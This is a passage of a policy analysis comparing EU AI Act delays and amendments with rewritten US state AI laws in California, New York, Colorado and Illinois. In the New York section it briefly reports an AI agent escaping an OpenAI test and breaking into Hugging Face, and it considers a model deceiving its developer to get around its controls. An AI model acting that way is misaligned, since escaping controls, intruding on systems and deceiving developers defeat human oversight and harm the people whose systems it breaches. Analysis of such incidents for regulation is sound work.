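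These advantages depend on companies believing that the date will hold. Legislators have already moved it once because the standards were late, so a company may reasonably expect them to move it again for the same reason. The law's preamble calls for the Commission to have support ready "in due time" but sets no interim deadlines for the standards. The postponement of the medical device rules included a filing deadline, and applications peaked around it. The AI law sets no similar deadline for companies, although it sets some for the Commission. For example, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties apply, the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring products after sale.

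The EU could also keep the date if the standards are not ready. The Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical requirements that it writes itself and that companies can use in place of a missing standard. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify when it may use them, as part of a reform meant to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. Common specifications would probably be rougher than a standard that industry experts had spent years on. But companies would have something to follow, and the experts would know that they could no longer postpone the duties by failing to agree.

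### What else the law changed

The same law made many changes unrelated to the dates. The table marks each main change as stronger, weaker or neutral for safety, using the six tests.

| Change | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | Stronger | Wider scope |
| AI Office supervises some AI systems directly | Stronger | Better enforceability |
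| Original maker of a system must help a company that turns it into a high-risk one | Stronger | More precise duty, with fines added |
| Registration of systems that companies claim are exempt | Slightly weaker | Duty kept, but with less information |
| AI literacy of staff | Weaker | Companies must support literacy, not ensure it |
| Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines for more companies | Weaker | Less documentation, less deterrence |
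| Clearer definition of a "safety component" | Slightly weaker | Better precision, somewhat narrower scope |
| Sensitive personal data may be used to find bias in any AI system | Neutral | Better bias testing, but more privacy risk |
| AI in machinery moves to the machinery law | Neutral if replacement rules arrive | Equivalent requirements due by August 2028 |
| Commission may switch off duties that duplicate product law | Neutral on paper | Overall protection must not fall |
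| Product certifiers may assess AI before they have a separate designation | Neutral | More capacity, with a deadline to apply for designation |

The new ban covers apps built to make such images. It also prohibits a company from selling a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make them with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the law only if they use a system to make such images. Companies and authorities will probably argue about what counts as "reasonable and adequate" precautions, but before the amendment the Act did not specifically prohibit these systems.

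Registration matters because companies decide for themselves whether they qualify for an exemption. A system used in hiring is exempt from the high-risk duties if it performs only a minor task that does not influence the decision, but its provider must still register it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed to abolish this step, and Caroli objected that companies could then avoid the rules without leaving a record. Parliament and the Council kept it but deleted two of the nine items that companies must enter, including the short summary of why the company thinks its system is exempt. Authorities can still demand the full assessment, but journalists and job applicants can no longer read the summary.

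The Commission also proposed weakening the literacy duty so that only the Commission and national governments would have to encourage AI literacy. The adopted law keeps a duty on companies, though a softer one than before. On both points, Parliament and the Council moved the bill back towards the original Act, which suggests that negotiations can also help people who want stricter rules. In the sustainability negotiations, they had done the opposite and cut more than the Commission had asked for.

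The relief for smaller companies is broad. Caroli estimates that small and medium-sized companies already made up about 98% of EU companies, and the law extends several of their benefits to the next size up. Most of these benefits are simpler forms rather than exemptions, but the change to fines is more substantial. For most breaches, the maximum fine for a larger company is €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company in the newly included group, it is now whichever is lower. The maximum for a company with a turnover of €100 million therefore drops from €15 million to €3 million. A €3 million fine could still hurt a company of that size, so the loss of deterrence may be modest.

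Central supervision is probably the most useful change for enforcement. When a model developer builds a hiring tool on its own model, the AI Office now supervises both, while a national authority supervises the same tool if a start-up builds it on somebody else's model. The AI Office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. It can inspect offices, demand access to systems and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. National authorities still supervise some sensitive uses, including AI used by the police and the courts. The law provides for "adequate resources" for the AI Office but leaves the amount to the normal budget process, and the office already had few staff for the models it supervises.

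The effect of the machinery change is the hardest to predict. An AI system that stops an industrial robot when a worker comes too close will no longer have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, when the duties for other regulated products begin. If the Commission finishes on time, the worker should be about as well protected as under the Act. If it is late, there will be a gap in protection, and the EU's record with guidance for high-risk AI gives some reason to expect a delay.

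### The frontier-model duties

Legislators did not amend Articles 51 to 55, which define GPAI models with systemic risk and set out their providers' safety duties. They also kept the date on which the AI Office could begin to impose fines.

Legislators changed a procedure for codes of practice, so the Commission can no longer approve the Code through a formal legal act. Instead, it must assess whether the Code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish its findings. Legislators reasoned that formal approval was unnecessary because the Code has limited legal effect. The change makes little practical difference to signatories.

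The frontier-model duties are a useful comparison because the same legislators faced the same calls for simplification. Business leaders had asked for a pause in these duties too in July 2025. The outcome most likely differed because the Code was finished, so legislators could not say that guidance was missing. The duties also affect only a handful of companies and had applied since August 2025, although the literacy duty was not spared despite already being in force.

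### How people judged the result

Banks, among others, welcomed the extra time, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, notes that the relief was partial, since from August 2026 companies still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot.

Critics objected as soon as the Commission published its plan. Euronews reported that experts and members of Parliament regretted the retreat from rules adopted only a year earlier. Verdict warned that the delay could put companies' speed to market ahead of people's rights and make enforcement uneven across the EU. The first warning is fair, because someone whose loan application is rejected by a faulty system in early 2027 will not be protected by the Act's testing and documentation rules. The second is less convincing. Several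 countries had no authority in place to enforce the rules, so enforcement would have been uneven even without a delay, unless the deadline had pushed those governments to act.

Caroli criticised the Commission for calling its amendments "technical in nature". Some of them reopened compromises that negotiators had fought over until January 2024, including the one on sensitive data. Parliament had insisted during those talks that the Act should not create a new legal ground for processing such data, but the Commission's proposal would create one. It would also let the makers of all AI systems use the data to look for bias. The adopted law permits this only where strictly necessary, and companies must delete the data afterwards. Caroli also noted that the Commission had made no proper impact assessment, and that companies, which usually demand one, did not complain.

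Vera Lúcia Raposo opposed the law for almost the opposite reason. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that its main problems are in its design, which new deadlines cannot fix. The standards have to work for hospitals, police forces and schools, so a standard that suits one may be nearly meaningless for another. Few certifiers can assess a product under both the AI Act and the other laws that cover it. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it when the new deadline arrives. In the meantime, she writes, companies with enough lawyers and money to cope with the uncertainty have an advantage.

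She makes an exception for the ban on sexual deepfakes, which she calls a good rule because it fixes a specific problem.

Raposo is right that postponement alone fixes nothing, and her point about standards having to serve very different sectors would hold even if all the standards were ready now. But she understates the law's attempts to fix the problems. It requires the Commission to request joint standards for companies that fall under both the AI Act and a product law, and it lets certifiers apply once instead of several times. She acknowledges some of these simplifications but doubts that there will be enough qualified certifiers, and the shortage of medical device certifiers supports her doubt. The standards have also made some progress, with the Commission citing the first one six weeks after she wrote.

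The extra time also gives legislators a chance to remove duties before they apply. The Commission's proposed revision of the medical device laws would treat AI in medical devices like AI in machinery, so the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to it directly. Under the original timetable, makers of AI for reading scans would have had to comply by August 2027, and many would already be paying to prepare. They now have until August 2028, and a company that expects the revision to pass has good reason to wait.

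## US state AI laws that were postponed, rewritten or replaced

Colorado postponed its law on high-risk AI once, then removed the law's main duties in May 2026, before any company had to comply with them. New York rewrote its law on frontier models within months of the governor signing it. California's governor vetoed a frontier-model bill in 2024 and signed a milder one in 2025, and Illinois passed its first such law in 2026. Neither of these two states changed a law it had already adopted.

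When a legislature postpones an adopted law, it suspends a duty that companies may already be preparing for, whereas passing a weaker law a year after a bill fails takes away no existing legal protection. The public still goes unprotected during that year, but the only alternative to the weaker law may have been no law.

### California: a veto and a second bill

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 1047*) and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. The table compares the vetoed text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with SB 53.

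| Subject | SB 1047, vetoed | SB 53, signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from January 2026 | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut a model down fully before training starts | No such duty |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Liability | Fines of up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30%; damages | Fines of up to $1 million |
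| Published plan | Safety protocol, with redactions | Framework, with redactions, and a report on each new model |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Risks of a company's own use | Statement within 30 days of first use, then yearly | Summary every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protection for employees |

The details of SB 53 come from the California Legislature's analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, from *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, and from BillTrack50, which gives the maximum fine. Earlier proposals included the shutdown and audit duties, but the final law does not, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*.

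SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but dropped most of the other obligations it would have placed on companies. It also weakened liability considerably, though the difference is easy to overstate. SB 1047 covered models whose training compute cost more than $100 million, so the maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. But those fines would have applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A company would not have been fined simply for failing to publish its safety plan, whereas SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million for that.

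After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. According to the California Assembly's analysis, SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations through a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. SB 1047 had already included the main tools, which were published plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection. The report gave legislators a reason to keep those tools and drop the rest of SB 1047, which led to a bill Newsom was willing to sign.

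SB 53 became stricter in one respect during drafting. An earlier version, described in another California Assembly analysis, covered disasters that killed more than 100 people, while the final law covers those that kill or seriously injure more than 50. According to the same analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for companies' plans, so each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

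The year between the bills probably did not weaken the requirements by itself. The legislature passed the strict text in August 2024, but the governor vetoed it, so anyone who wanted a law while he was in office had to write one he would accept.

### New York: a signature with conditions

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, she said that its duties lacked "adequate specificity" and that legislators had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the changes on 27 March 2026. The original would have taken effect that month, 90 days after becoming law, but the new version applies from 1 January 2027.

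The first version of New York's RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required "appropriate safeguards" and test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The replacement, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops all of these duties and instead requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten subjects, follow it, and report on each new model. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, California requires identical frameworks and reports.

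Hochul had a point about specificity, since two lawyers could easily disagree about which risks are "unreasonable". But the ten subjects cover what a company must write about, not how safe a model must be. Under the original text, the attorney general could have argued that a model was too dangerous to release. Now she has to show that the company broke its own framework, misled the public or failed to file something.

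The new law does add one useful duty. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This addresses the problem Zhu found, that many changes to developers' frameworks went unexplained.

Both versions give companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, but the second defines incidents more narrowly. The first required a company to report the theft of a model's parameters if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm, while the second requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury. The first definition would probably have covered the agent that escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face. If a similar escape caused no injuries or catastrophe, the second would cover it only if the model had deceived its developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

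Maximum fines fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The first text also let the attorney general seek an injunction, a provision missing from the second.

The amended law improved supervision by creating an office within the state's financial regulator to administer it, funded by large developers. These developers must send the office summaries of the risks from their own use of their models, normally every three months. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it may be able to obtain some of the information excluded by the narrower definition of an incident.

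MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law lacks the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. Legislators had removed both before passing the bill in 2025, so their absence is not due to the governor's changes.

### Colorado: postponed, then replaced

Colorado's 2024 law covered AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. It required companies to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, run risk-management programmes and assess their systems' effects. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revisit it before it took effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree in their 2025 session, then moved the start date to 30 June 2026 at a special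 session that year.

Six weeks before that date, Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table shows how the main duties changed, based on the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* and Consumer Finance Monitor's account of the old law.

| Duty in the 2024 law | In the 2026 law |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Removed |
| Risk-management programme | Removed |
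| Impact assessments | Removed |
| Notice to the people affected | Kept |
| Right to correct wrong data | Kept |
| Right to appeal | Kept as human review, where commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement by the attorney general | Kept, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

If a landlord uses scoring software and rejects a tenant, Colorado's new law requires the landlord to explain the software's role within 30 days. The tenant can correct false data and ask for a person to reconsider. These rights help if the software confused her with somebody else, but much less if it gives lower scores to a whole group, because one tenant cannot see the pattern. The old law would have required the landlord to look for such patterns in advance. Discrimination is still illegal under other Colorado laws, but someone has to discover it before those laws can be enforced.

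*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, objects that the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. The new law is more precise about some of the remaining duties. For example, a human reviewer must have the authority to overrule the software and must not simply accept its output. The attorney general must write rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, the day the duties start, so companies may again have little time to read the guidance. Legislators expected the attorney general's department to need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee and provided $46,190.

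Among the states, Colorado most clearly supports the critics of delay. Opponents of the original law failed to change it in 2025 but got more time, and they succeeded in changing it before the new start date. Polis had already asked for changes when he signed the law, so the demand for them predated the postponement. But if the law had started in February 2026, companies would have begun assessing their systems before legislators changed it, and legislators would have had some evidence of the assessments' costs and findings.

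### Illinois: a later law with audits

Illinois's SB 315 is evidence that later AI laws are not always weaker. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law largely copies the definitions and structure of the California and New York laws, but adds the audits and stronger internal channels for whistleblowers.

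From 1 January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year. As Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out:

- The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.
- The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises.
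- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit mainly checks whether the company has published and followed its own framework, not whether its models are safe. A company with a lax framework could pass by following it. The outside testing in the EU's Code examines the risks of a particular model. SB 1047's auditors would also have checked compliance with a duty of reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. The company chooses and pays its own auditor, as medical device makers do.

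The long wait for Illinois's audits is lead time with a fixed end date, which gives potential auditors a reason to hire staff. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the wait gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Still, SB 1047's audits would have started two years earlier. By the break-even calculation, a rule with a ten-year life must become 25% better to make up for a two-year wait, but the Illinois audits are narrower than SB 1047's.

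Illinois did not get a stricter law by drafting for longer. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the sponsor filed the first substantive text on 11 May 2026 and the House approved the bill 110 to 0 16 days later. Legislators could move quickly because two other states had already settled most of the wording. AI companies supported the bill, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). They may have had little reason to resist, since large developers already had to publish similar frameworks elsewhere.

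### The six tests

The first three columns compare each state's later text with its earlier one. The last compares Illinois's law with California's SB 53.

| Test | California | New York | Colorado | Illinois and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Narrower: no duties for data-centre operators | Mixed: revenue threshold added, but some duties for smaller developers | Narrower: only tools that materially influence decisions | Similar |
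| Precision | Better on what to publish | Better on what to publish | Better on human review | Similar |
| Bindingness | Weaker: no release ban | Weaker: no release ban | Weaker: no duty to prevent discrimination | Similar |
| Independent checking | Weaker: no audits | Slightly better: a specialist office | Weaker: no impact assessments for officials to examine | Stronger: yearly audits |
| Timing of disclosure | Mixed: slower incident reports, more frequent risk summaries | Mixed: fewer incidents count, but new risk summaries | Similar | Better: 72 hours instead of 15 days |
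| Enforceability | Mixed: lower fines that cover more violations | Mixed: lower fines, but an office with rule-making power | Weaker: usually 60 days to fix violations | Slightly stronger: up to $3 million for repeat violations |

The three rewrites made the laws more precise and less binding. Officials can easily check whether a company has published a document or sent a notice, but those duties do less than the original ones to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model or using a biased one. California's law is weaker only than an earlier bill that never became law, while New York and Colorado removed duties that their legislatures had passed and their governors had signed.

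### Pressure from Washington

National Law Review reports that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but a state may weaken its law under the threat of a federal override, whether or not it also delays the law.

This pressure was strongest in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI sued over the 2024 law, and the Justice Department challenged its provision on diversity, equity and inclusion. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) reports that the replacement omits that provision. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the old law on 27 April 2026. Legislators then had to choose between replacing the law and leaving the dispute to the courts. But Governor Polis had asked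 for changes in 2024, before Trump returned to office, so federal pressure cannot explain why the rewriting began.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) also cites the EU's agreement to postpone its high-risk rules as a sign of the same worry about overregulation. That agreement came in May 2026, the same month Colorado passed its new law, so it was probably too late to affect the law's text much.

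The timing of New York's changes is consistent with federal influence, but no public document connects the order to a particular change. Copying California's requirements would have helped answer the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues still make that complaint about the Illinois law. Hochul's own objections explain New York's changes equally well.

Illinois faced the same federal threat seven months later and passed a stricter law, with Republican co-sponsors in both chambers. One likely reason for the difference is that Illinois's law applies to only a few developers, some of which supported it, while Colorado's applied to employers, landlords and lenders across the state. EU legislators similarly postponed the rules that affected many businesses and left the frontier-model duties in place.

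Illinois's law also lets a developer comply with a federal standard instead of the state's, but only if the federal standard requires equivalent audits and incident reports. Congress could still override the state law with a weaker one, because this condition limits only what Illinois officials can accept.
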